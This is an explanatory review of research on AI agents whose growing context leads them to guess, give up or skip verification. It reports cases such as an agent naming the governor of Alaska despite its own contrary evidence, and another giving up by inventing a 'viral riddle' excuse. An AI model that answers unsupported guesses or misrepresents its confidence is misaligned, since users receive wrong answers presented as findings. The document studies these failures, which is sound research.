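# Does accumulated context make AI agents commit too early instead of verifying?

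## How an agent's context grows and what it means to commit too early

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many small steps. It searches the web or runs a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives an answer. Its context, the text it works from, grows because nearly everything it reads and writes is kept for the next step. Researchers have found that some agents guess or give up long before they run out of room for more text, but disagree about how often this happens and whether the accumulated text itself causes it.

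### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out the version of the loop that many agents still follow. The model writes a piece of reasoning, then an action, and then receives an observation, which is the result of the action. Their question-answering agent had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. Formally, the model chooses action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the context

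$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which is every observation $o$ and action $a$ so far. The reasoning goes into the context as well, although it changes nothing in the outside world.

A language model only produces text, so separate software, called the harness, carries out the actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a tool request or a final message. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

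The harness resends everything because the model keeps no memory between calls. If the last ten searches were missing from the prompt, the agent couldn't tell that it had run them. Appending also saves computation, because the provider can reuse work from the previous call as long as the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin explains that when a setting changes mid-conversation, Codex preserves this saving where possible by adding a new message instead of editing an old one.

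Harnesses often cap the number of turns, but before reaching the cap, the model normally gets no outside signal that the work is done. On each turn, it chooses between another action and a final answer based on the accumulated text, so that text could plausibly affect when the agent stops as well as how well it answers.

### How fast the text piles up

An agent might start with 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions, tool descriptions and the question, then add 3,000 tokens with each search. After 30 searches, its context would hold 4,000 + 30 × 3,000 = 94,000 tokens, or roughly 70,000 English words. The opening 4,000 tokens, which include the question, would then make up about 4% of the context.

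The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the newer Claude models and 200,000 for the others. The agent above has used 47% of the smaller window and less than 10% of the larger one. It could run about 65 searches in total before filling the smaller window, and about 330 before filling the larger one. The number of tokens the model reads across all calls grows faster than the context, because each call rereads the context from the beginning. Running 30 searches and writing a final answer takes 31 calls, which together feed the model about 1.5 million tokens.

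These figures are illustrative, but real systems come close to them. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of search agents on a fixed collection of documents, each search returns five results of up to 512 tokens, so one search can add up to 2,560 tokens, not counting the model's reasoning. The sample coding session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window* opens with 4,200 tokens of standing instructions. Project notes and other automatically loaded material bring the total to 7,850 before the user types anything. The user's request adds 45 tokens, and each file the agent reads adds 1,100 to 2,400.

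Early agents had much shorter runs. Yao and colleagues stopped theirs after seven steps on one set of questions because more steps did not improve the results. Search agents now make tens or even hundreds of calls on a hard question, according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Systems differ in what they keep in the context. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default on its newer models and removes it on many older ones. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Two agents that have run the same 30 searches may therefore have rather different contexts, which makes experiments on "long context" harder to compare.

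### Guessing, giving up, skipping verification and overconfidence

Much of the evidence on early stopping comes from search questions with several clues. The answers are hard to find but easy to test, so an agent that has a candidate can usually check it with little effort. BrowseComp, a widely used benchmark, consists of 1,266 such questions. *FALCA* (2026), which presents a training method for search agents, notes that solving them often means eliminating plausible candidates that fit only some of the clues. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart, 140 of the 300 verified questions ask for the one answer that meets several independent conditions.

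Xia and colleagues reproduce a question in which an agent had to identify a state from three clues and name its governor in 2005. As of 2023, the state has the lowest population density in its country, shares its state bird with another state, and has a border of more than 800 km with a neighbouring state. The correct answer is Shilendra Kumar Singh, governor of Arunachal Pradesh in north-eastern India, but the agent answered Frank Murkowski, governor of Alaska.

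The agent guessed, giving an answer that its own evidence did not support. In its closing reasoning, it noted that Alaska neither shares its bird with another US state nor borders one, so two of the three clues failed. It considered Wyoming and Montana, found that neither fit, suggested that the question might contain mistakes, and named Murkowski anyway. It did not consider any country other than the United States in this reasoning.

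If the agent had given up, it would have reported that it could not identify the state. That would have been more honest than naming Murkowski, and less harmful for most users. But the user would still have no answer, and a search for thinly populated Indian states might have supplied one.

Skipping verification is different from what the Alaska agent did, which was to test its candidate against the clues and then set the result aside. An agent would have skipped verification if it had read that Arunachal Pradesh is India's most thinly populated state and named Singh without looking up the bird or the border. Singh is the right answer, so a count of right answers would not reveal the missing check. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows an agent that does verify its candidate. It is looking for a musician and finds a good candidate in Gyedu-Blay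 Ambolley, then runs a further search on awards, a 2013 interview and the album's label before answering.

An agent is overconfident when it overstates the probability that its answers are right. Agents given the standard BrowseComp prompt are told to state this probability as a percentage. An agent that named Murkowski at 95% would look overconfident, but one answer isn't enough to tell. It is overconfident if clearly fewer than 95% of its answers are right across the many questions where it states 95%. An agent can also guess without being overconfident, for example by naming Murkowski and stating a 10% chance of being right.

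Keeping these apart matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. Telling an agent never to give up will probably turn some refusals into guesses, and telling it to answer only when certain will probably do the reverse.

### When stopping is premature

None of this behaviour is a mistake in itself. Premature commitment means settling on an answer, or giving up, when the agent could still have run another check or search that would have been worth the effort.

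Suppose an agent has a candidate that is right with probability 0.6. It can run a perfect check, one that always tells right from wrong, at a cost of 0.05 points. A right answer scores 1 and abstaining (declining to answer) scores 0. No further search is possible, so if the check fails the agent abstains. The expected scores then depend on what a wrong answer costs:

| | Wrong answer scores −1 | Wrong answer scores 0 |
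|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Check first | 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Abstain at once | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty for wrong answers, the check raises the expected score from 0.2 to 0.55, so an agent that answers at once has committed too early. Without a penalty, the check lowers the expected score from 0.6 to 0.55, so guessing is better. In that case the check can only replace a wrong answer with an abstention, which also scores 0, and running it deducts 0.05.

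More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the candidate is right, $c$ the cost of the check and $L$ the number of points a wrong answer loses. Answering at once is worth $p - (1-p)L$ and checking first is worth $p - c$, so checking beats answering at once when

$$(1-p)L > c.$$

In the example, even a mild penalty makes the check worthwhile, as long as it is above 0.125. With a penalty of 1, checking beats answering at once until the agent is 95% sure.

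Real checks are imperfect. If this one caught only half of the wrong candidates, checking first would be worth 0.35 with a penalty of 1, still more than the 0.2 from guessing. The assumption that the agent can't search again matters more, since agents can usually keep looking after a candidate fails. Suppose another search lowers the payoff by 0.1 and finds the right answer with probability 0.3. Checking first is then worth 0.55 + 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.63, more than the 0.6 from guessing, even though wrong answers carry no penalty. So on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing early is sensible when the agent has little chance of finding a better answer, but not in every case.

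The same reasoning applies to giving up. If abstaining scores 0, quitting is too early if the agent's chance of finding the right answer with more work is greater than the cost of that work.

By this definition, an agent can commit too early and still be right, as with Singh and the unchecked bird. It can also be wrong without having committed too early, if it made every worthwhile check and found no problem. Researchers seldom know the probabilities and trade-offs involved, so they have to infer that an agent committed too early from indirect signs, such as the same model solving the same question on other attempts.

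### From lost accuracy to early endings

Early research on long contexts measured accuracy. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. The models generally did best when that passage was at the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. With either 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

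Later models showed a somewhat different pattern. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text. On long inputs they often did better with the key fact in the middle than at the start.

*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models on tasks that stayed equally hard while the input grew. Accuracy fell as the input got longer, and "context rot" is now a common name for that decline. In the report's retrieval test, the position of the sentence the models had to find made no notable difference.

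The Chroma report also gives an early hint of how models end a task. In one experiment, models answered questions about a chat history using either the full text (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All of them did better with the short version, and the gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they abstained. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it could not work out the number of days between two events because the history did not give the dates, although the history did give them. In another experiment, with misleading near-matches planted in the text, the GPT models often gave confident wrong answers. But the models answered each question in a single reply, with no search to continue. The long chat histories also contained some misleading passages, so length was not the only difference.

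Reports on multi-step work from around the same time pointed in both directions. *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, an essay from June 2025, collects several. Google DeepMind reported that a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent playing Pokémon tended to repeat old actions instead of forming new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, though it called this observation anecdotal. Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce gave models a task in instalments and found that they often attempted a full solution too early, then relied on it too heavily. Xia and colleagues note that most work on context rot had used single long inputs. They sorted the ways search agents end their episodes into giving up, answering with doubts, answering with confidence, and running out of turns or context space.

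There are now four main views, and more than one of them could be true of the same agent:

- Extra text alone, even when it is irrelevant, makes models check their answers less.
- A record of failed attempts makes agents give up or guess.
- Models misjudge how much room they have left and wrap up their work too soon.
- Agents more often make the opposite mistake and go on long after they should have stopped.

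## The case that extra text alone makes models check less

According to the first of these views, an agent can stop checking its answers because its context fills up with text irrelevant to its next decision, even if it hasn't failed at anything or run short of context space. Long-running agents often accumulate such text, because much of their context tends to be old search results they no longer need.

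*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) provides the main evidence for this view. It compares a model's reasoning traces for the same problem with and without unrelated text in the context. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering.

### The same problem in four settings

In the baseline setting, the prompt contained one problem and an instruction to reason step by step. In the long-input setting, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, came before the problem. In the multi-turn setting, the conversation already contained an unrelated problem and its answer. In the paired setting, the prompt contained two independent problems, and the researchers halved the number of reasoning tokens to get a figure for each. None of the added text included a failed attempt at the problem, and every setting had the same limit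 of 80,000 reasoning tokens.

Five models worked through the 400 olympiad problems of IMOAnswerBench, a mathematics benchmark. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of reasoning tokens:

| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | After an unrelated problem | Paired with a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5%, 28,771 | 67.8%, 16,415 | 67.0%, 17,404 | 62.4%, 20,165 |
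| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7%, 9,240 | 67.0%, 6,252 | 71.0%, 7,530 | 52.8%, 5,635 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8%, 24,180 | 64.0%, 11,876 | 69.3%, 19,831 | 64.0%, 17,408 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8%, 23,090 | 80.3%, 19,879 | 82.5%, 21,693 | 67.0%, 13,653 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8%, 29,615 | 70.8%, 23,380 | 72.8%, 30,421 | 65.0%, 19,630 |

Accuracy fell in all 15 comparisons with the baseline, though sometimes only slightly, and reasoning got shorter in 14 of them. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, whose reasoning was about 3% longer after an unrelated problem. The paired setting lowered accuracy the most overall, but it is also the hardest to interpret because the second problem adds work as well as text.

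The largest cut in reasoning came on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. After one unrelated problem, Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning fell by 74%, from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, but its accuracy barely changed, from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b lost much more accuracy. With Shakespeare in the prompt, its reasoning fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711 and its accuracy from 78.3% to 57.6%. After an unrelated problem, it used 4,476 tokens and scored 72.5%. Its reasoning was similar in length in these two settings, yet its accuracy differed by about 15 points, so shorter reasoning is probably not the only way long inputs lower accuracy.

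Even a few hundred extra tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on MATH-500, a set of easier mathematics problems, and longer additions cut it by half. Text related to the task had a similar effect to Shakespeare's plays. When Rodionov and colleagues used olympiad lemmas and their proofs instead, the model wrote 15,465 tokens and scored 68.0%, almost the same as with the plays. It also wrote less on programming problems, where its accuracy fell by only two points after long input. When the researchers switched off the model's reasoning mode, its responses to MATH-500 problems shrank by only 19%, compared with 53% for its reasoning traces when the mode was on.

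### Where the cut falls

A shorter trace might contain just as much checking if the model found the answer sooner. To test this, the researchers located the first candidate answer in each of Qwen3-32B's MATH-500 traces. When the prompt contained only the problem, the candidate appeared, on average, 797 tokens into a 3,421-token trace. More than three quarters of the reasoning came after the model had an answer it could have submitted.

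With Shakespeare in the prompt, the candidate appeared after 698 tokens and the trace ended at 2,375. The part before the candidate shrank by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%. The imbalance was larger in the other two models examined. Their figures imply cuts of about 10% before the candidate and 51% after it for Qwen3.5-27B, and about 3% and 54% for Gemma 4 31B.

The text after a first candidate answer can include things other than verification, such as a new attempt after a wrong answer. So Rodionov and colleagues also sorted the sentences of Qwen3-32B's traces by function and looked at what followed a statement of the final answer. The trace ended right there in 57% of cases at baseline and 68% with Shakespeare in the context.

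They also read the traces for signs that the plays had confused the model and found none. When Qwen3-32B mentioned the plays, it noted that they were irrelevant and went back to the mathematics. This makes the result more worrying for agents, because a model can correctly identify text as useless and still check its work less when that text is present.

### Identical reasoning, different context

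Another explanation still has to be ruled out: the added text might change the reasoning itself. For instance, it might lead the model to a more direct solution, which the model then checks less. In that case, the text would not directly affect the decision to stop.

The researchers separated the two by holding the reasoning fixed. They took traces that Qwen3-32B had written with added text in the prompt and cut the last 64 tokens from each, so the reasoning was almost finished. They then placed each truncated trace after different versions of the prompt, had the model write another 64 tokens, and counted how many traces ended. When the prompt contained only the problem, 21% ended. This rose to 26% with 128 tokens of irrelevant text and 46% with 16,000 tokens.

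Words that usually introduce a second look also became rarer. "Wait" appeared in 11% of continuations with no added text and in 5% with 16,000 tokens, and "alternatively" fell from 17% to 5%. In one trace, the model had worked out that 196 has nine divisors. It proposed another check when no text had been added, but wrote its final answer when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare preceded the same reasoning. Nine is correct, so the check would not have improved the answer in this case.

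This is the best single piece of evidence for the view, since the traces are identical up to the cut and only the surrounding text differs. Qwen3.5-27B behaved similarly. Of its traces written with Shakespeare in the prompt, 3.1% ended when the plays were removed and 11.0% when they were present. The evidence is weaker for Gemma 4 31B, where the figure was 16.1% either way, although an unrelated earlier exchange raised it to 32.9% for the same traces. Gemma's reasoning after the first candidate was still less than half as long with Shakespeare present, so in that model the plays presumably take effect earlier in the trace rather than at the moment of stopping.

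A further test measured whether added text also raises the model's confidence. The researchers again cut the last 64 tokens, then inserted a sentence in which the model rated its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Among traces that Qwen3-32B had written with only the problem in the prompt, it gave the top rating to 62.0% when no text was added, 68.0% with 128 tokens of irrelevant text and 90.4% with 16,000. For traces written with Shakespeare in the prompt, the share rose from 41.2% to 85.4%.

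These jumps are smaller than they look, because the model nearly always picked one of the two highest ratings and most of the movement is from "Highly likely" to "Almost certain". When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the share of baseline traces rated 99 rose from 85.9% to 90.4%. They did not compare the ratings with accuracy, so the test doesn't show which setting gave more realistic ratings. It does show that the rating depends on something with no bearing on whether the solution is right. Higher confidence could plausibly lead a model to skip checks, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does. Confidence at the end of a real search is a separate matter, because the agent's context then also contains evidence about the answer.

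### Asking for another check

If the only problem were that models stop too soon, making them continue should fix it. Rodionov and colleagues took traces for the olympiad problems that were written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, and added "Wait, let's check everything again." The model then continued with the plays either left in its context or removed.

Gemma 4 31B had scored 67.0% with the plays. The forced check raised this to 68.3% when the plays stayed and 71.8% when they were removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 67.8% to 68.5% when the plays stayed and 69.3% when they were removed, still well below the 74.5% it scored on the problems alone. Both models also added fewer tokens during the check when the plays stayed, about 1,800 each, compared with about 4,000 for Gemma and 3,450 for Qwen when the plays were removed.

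Removing the plays changed the number of correct answers by about 14 out of 400 for Gemma and 3 for Qwen, so only Gemma's result provides much evidence. If that result holds up, telling a model to double-check will help less in a crowded context than in a clean one.

Models still reasoned less with the extra text when they were prompted at the start to put in more effort. The researchers tried several such prompts and kept the best, which DeepSeek V4's developers use for maximum reasoning effort. It includes instructions to test the logic against every edge case and leave no assumption unchecked. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more both with and without Shakespeare, so the plays still cut its reasoning by 51%. Gemma's cut stayed at 32%. The prompt had little effect on Qwen3.5-27B, whose cut was 44% instead of 43%.

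The accuracy results were more encouraging. With the Shakespeare text present, the prompt raised Gemma's score from 67.0% to 70.9% and Qwen's from 67.8% to 70.5%, though gpt-oss-120b dropped from 64.0% to 61.8%. Qwen improved while writing slightly fewer tokens, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Retraining a smaller model on examples with added text had roughly the opposite result, restoring the length of its reasoning but not all of its accuracy.

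### When the missing checks matter

Checking less is premature commitment only if the skipped checks were worth doing, and on easy problems they often weren't. The researchers ran each of 30 olympiad problems 50 times with and without added Shakespeare text, using Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. With the added text, accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. On easy ones, the shorter reasoning may have been more efficient.

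Over the whole olympiad set, the tokens saved don't seem worth the lost accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 12,356 fewer tokens per problem after Shakespeare and lost 6.7 points of accuracy, or about 27 correct answers out of 400. If the shorter reasoning explains the entire loss, each additional correct answer would have taken about 184,000 more tokens, which cost 29 cents at the $1.56 per million tokens that the researchers list for this model. The real cost would be higher, since part of the loss probably has other causes, but for most purposes a correct answer to a hard problem is worth far more than that. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash's 74% cut on GPQA-Diamond came with a loss of 0.9 points, or about two questions out of 198, which could easily be chance.

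Applying these results to agents requires further assumptions. Text from Shakespeare is easy to dismiss as irrelevant, whereas an agent's old search results are partly relevant, and the agent may have to work out which parts. Checking in these experiments meant thinking for longer, while a search agent often checks by running another search, and a model could do less of one without doing less of the other. Rodionov and colleagues note that their settings are synthetic, that they did not test agents, and that they have no explanation of what happens inside the model.

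### Tests inside agent episodes

The most direct way to carry the experiment over is to pad an agent's context with filler. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) did this and found that many agents completed fewer tasks as the padding grew. In one comparison, the success rate on harmless tasks was 10 percentage points lower with 200,000 tokens of padding than with none. But a lower success rate doesn't show whether the agents checked less. Irrelevant text can also have the opposite effect. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), agents with distracting text in their context repeatedly called retrieval and other tools, and so collected even more irrelevant text.

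*Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) counted how often an agent checked which key worked before opening a simulated door. The agent was a DeepSeek model with reasoning switched off, and a register in its prompt listed the working key. It could open the door immediately or first call a tool that repeated the register's contents. With no earlier conversation, it called the tool in 14 of 48 sessions. It never called the tool in another 48 sessions, where the same task followed a two-line exchange in which a user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant replied "Understood."

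This result appears to show the same effect with real actions, but only modestly supports the view. The inspection tool could not give the agent any new information, and the door opened in every session, so skipping the check was the better choice. Four paragraphs about penguins had no more effect than one sentence, but the count was already zero and could not fall further. The assistant's curt reply may have mattered as much as the extra text, and Yin did not determine which was responsible. Simply reordering the list of tools also changed how often the agent checked. In a follow-up experiment, it checked first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was.

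*Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test. Qwen3-8B, a small model, worked through 32 chains of tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Each chain had four different tasks followed by a repeat of the first. The agent either started every task with a fresh context or kept everything from the earlier tasks in its context. With a fresh context, it always reasoned before its first action. With the history kept, it wrote no reasoning at the start of 84 of the 128 later tasks. It also solved 17 of the 96 later tasks that were new to it, compared with 30 when it started fresh.

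That is a large drop in both thinking and success, in a setting where the agent acts and gets results back. But the agent with the long history made slightly more calls per task, about 7.1 against 6.8, so the result doesn't quite show early stopping. The history also consisted of similar tasks in the same simulation, so the agent may have been repeating a routine rather than responding to the extra text alone. A variant of the experiment showed some sign of this. When Wisznia and colleagues deleted the earlier reasoning but left empty reasoning blocks in its place, the agent began 117 of the 128 later tasks with an empty block of its own.

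*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on archiving files without touching locked ones, while background events changed which files were locked. The model broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts when it acted without reasoning, and in no more than 2.3% when it reasoned before each action. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping all the earlier reasoning in the prompt lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, so a longer context was not harmful in itself.

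Checking can also fall when the context gets shorter, which is harder to reconcile with the view that extra text alone makes models check less. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (Hristov, 2026), a second model rewrote an agent's earlier reasoning as terse notes and left its tool calls and their results unchanged. The agent then continued from either the original or the notes. Its later reasoning was shorter with the notes in 151 of 172 comparisons, while the number of correct outcomes barely changed, from 165 out of 174 with the original to 166 with the notes.

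Hristov also ran a coding test in which the original history and a shorter version written as notes led to the same candidate program and the same test results. Among successful runs, a DeepSeek model wrote at least 350 tokens of reasoning before submitting in 61.1% of those with the original history and in none of those with the notes. Hristov chose the 350-token threshold after the fact, and the figures leave out failed runs, so they are best read as an illustration. Still, if the amount of text were all that mattered, the notes should have led to more checking. The agent seems instead to have copied their brevity.

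Agents can pick up checking habits in the same way. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as scheduling a meeting, using tools whose details sometimes changed without notice. Where agents new to the job needed the documentation, 70% to 100% of them looked it up before acting. Among agents that had already done a similar job in the same conversation, at most 6% looked it up, and most failed when a tool's details had changed.

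This history was relevant to the task, unlike Shakespeare or penguins. Xu and colleagues then replaced it with histories they had written themselves, some of which showed the assistant reading back its result after making a change. Of the agents given a history with this step, 84% read back their own result, compared with 17% of those given a history without it.

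## The case that a record of failed attempts makes agents give up or guess

If agents pick up checking habits from their history, they might pick up a pattern of failure too. After 30 fruitless searches, an agent's context is full of dead ends and the agent's own remarks that it can't find the answer. According to the second view, this record leads the agent to stop, and a context of the same length showing steady progress would do much less harm.

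### How search agents end their episodes

The main evidence comes from Xia and colleagues, who tested GLM-4.7, its successor GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 because the study required reading the models' reasoning, which providers usually encrypt. The agents could take up to 100 turns and use their whole context window, which holds 256,000 tokens for the Qwen model and about 200,000 for the others. The questions came from BrowseComp (a sample of 100 questions), BrowseComp-Plus, and xbench-DeepSearch, another test of web search. The researchers generally ran each test five times.

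A separate judge model, gpt-oss-120b, then sorted the episodes into the study's four endings: giving up, an uncertain answer, a confident answer, or no answer because the agent ran out of turns or context. An answer counted as uncertain if the agent's last reasoning described some condition as still unconfirmed, and as confident if the agent believed the answer met every condition.

The judge classified each episode five times, and the majority label was used. Two researchers labelled 300 episodes by hand using the judge's instructions, and the judge agreed with them 98.7% of the time. The labels therefore seem to describe reliably what the agents wrote, though the written reasoning may not show why the agents acted as they did.

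An inconclusive search failure is an episode that ends in giving up or in an uncertain answer that is wrong. On BrowseComp, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's episodes ended this way. The full results on that benchmark, as percentages of all episodes, were:

| Model | Right | Wrong and confident | Wrong and uncertain | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
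| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |

Confident wrong answers were more frequent in short episodes. As episodes got longer, accuracy dropped sharply, and giving up and uncertain wrong answers became the most common outcomes well before the context window was full. None of the BrowseComp episodes ran out of turns or context. GLM-4.7 averaged only 27.7 tool calls per question, with 100 turns available.

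Long episodes also tend to involve harder questions, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a record of failure makes agents give up or guess. Even if it does, that would explain only some of the errors. On xbench-DeepSearch, all four models gave confident wrong answers more often than they failed inconclusively (27.0% of episodes against 17.0% for GLM-4.7). An agent that gives a confident answer isn't stopping because it is stuck, so a record of failure probably has little to do with those mistakes.

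### Models that give up and models that guess

GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 were right about equally often on BrowseComp, but they failed in different ways. GLM-4.7 gave up about twice as often as it gave an uncertain wrong answer, while MiniMax-M2.5 gave uncertain wrong answers about nine times as often as it gave up. If a record of failure pushes agents to stop, something else must determine whether they give up or guess. The most likely candidate seems to be how each developer trained its model.

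Half of MiniMax's BrowseComp episodes ended in an uncertain answer, and only about one in 28 of those answers was right. The benchmark's accuracy score doesn't penalize wrong answers, so these guesses didn't lower the model's score, but a user would get mostly wrong answers.

A model that gives up less often can also give more wrong answers. GLM-5.0 gave up in 18.6% of episodes, 20 percentage points less than GLM-4.7. Its share of right answers was 10.8 points higher, but its share of wrong answers, counting both confident and uncertain ones, was 9.2 points higher.

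One of the study's example episodes shows an agent giving up. In the question, two siblings married into the same family, one had six children, one was killed by a jealous partner, two had affairs, and one had a child who died in front of their mother. The agent had to name the third-born, soul singer Bobby Womack. In its last reasoning, the agent wrote that it had run out of search options. It had decided that the question was a viral riddle from Instagram and TikTok, which it couldn't open, and suggested that the answer might be "Me" or "You".

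Nothing in the question suggests a riddle, and the clues read much more like a biography. The agent seems to have come up with an explanation for its failed searches and then used it as a reason to stop. The agent that named the governor of Alaska did something similar when it suggested the question contained mistakes. Both explanations fit a long run of failed searches, but two episodes can't show that the failures caused them.

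### Failures on questions the model can solve

Agents might end inconclusively only because the questions are too hard for them, in which case stopping would often be sensible. To check this, Xia and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of a model's five attempts succeeded. They counted a question as low difficulty if four or five attempts were right, and as medium difficulty if two or three were.

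Inconclusive search failures made up a large part of the failed attempts even in these two groups, particularly on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. Each model tried each question five times, so a model that failed once on a low-difficulty question got the other four attempts right and was clearly able to find the answer. It also usually had plenty of turns and context left. This is the study's best evidence that the agents stopped too early.

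The evidence still has a gap, because an agent's chance of success from where it stopped can differ from its chance from a fresh start. Suppose a model solves a question in 80% of fresh attempts, but one attempt has followed a wrong lead for 60,000 tokens and now has only a 10% chance of recovering. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, continuing is worthwhile only if the penalty for the extra work is below 0.1 points, while a fresh attempt is worthwhile at any penalty below 0.8. In that case, the accumulated context has still lowered the agent's chance of success, but stopping may be a fairly good response.

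### The struggle score

A more direct test of this view must measure failure in the record separately from the record's length. Xia and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b label each step of an episode as struggling or not, based on the agent's reasoning at that step. A step counted as struggling if the agent wrote that it still couldn't find or verify the answer, repeated failed attempts, expressed uncertainty after several steps, or changed strategy because the current one wasn't working. Planning and ordinary exploration did not count. The model's labels matched human labels on 91.4% of 198 steps.

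The struggle score is the percentage of steps with this label, so an agent that struggled in 12 of 30 steps scores 40%. The researchers sorted episodes by struggle score and length. Among episodes of similar length, those with higher scores generally ended in inconclusive search failures more often. Among episodes with similar scores, longer ones generally also failed this way more often. This held for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp-Plus, and broadly for all four models on BrowseComp.

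The view predicts the first of these results. The second might support the rival view that extra text alone is enough, but an accumulation of failures could also explain it. A 40% score means 4 struggling steps in a 10-step episode and 20 in a 50-step episode, so the longer record contains five times as many signs of failure at the same score.

Neither result shows that struggling causes failed endings, because hard questions produce more of both and the researchers did not vary the amount of struggling themselves. The score also overlaps with the outcome. If the agent says in its last reasoning that it can't verify its answer, the judge can count that both as a struggling step and as a sign of an uncertain ending. This adds only about three points to the score in a 30-step episode, but it adds more in a shorter one.

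### Telling the agent to continue

Xia and colleagues sent agents up to two prompts to keep going whenever an episode ended in an inconclusive search failure. The prompts barely lowered failure rates, which suggests that the agents weren't simply stopping too soon. GLM-4.7's failure rate went from 58.2% to 57.8% on BrowseComp, a difference of two episodes in 500. It went from 26.0% to 25.9% on BrowseComp-Plus and stayed at 17.0% on xbench-DeepSearch. Qwen3.5's rates fell by no more than 0.4 points on any of the three benchmarks.

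The researchers used the prompt only after runs they already knew had failed, so it couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Even with this advantage, it had almost no effect.

This fits the idea that the record of failure influences agents more than a single instruction to continue. But the agents might have been too far off track by then for more searching to help, or they might have made only a token effort before stopping again. We can't tell from the failure rates which explanation is right. Xia and colleagues favour the first, partly because methods that shorten the context made inconclusive endings much rarer on BrowseComp. The mathematics experiments with Shakespeare's plays are a weak parallel, since telling Gemma to check everything again helped more when the researchers also removed the plays.

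### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Xia and colleagues only observed agents with different histories. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rewrote models' histories in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a much simpler task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models got the first turn right almost every time.

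Even so, the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without reasoning first. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have an 86% chance. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new reply wrong. If the invented total was 45 when it should have been 40, and the next word was worth −12, a reply of 33 counted as correct.

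Even with an error-free history, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is evidence that length does some harm by itself. The largest models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect in this condition, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another wrong total is a likely continuation of a series of wrong totals.

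The same mechanism could plausibly affect a search agent. After 20 remarks that the answer is still missing, the agent may well conclude that it can't find the answer. But the experiment doesn't test this, because the models had to reply on every turn and could not stop early.

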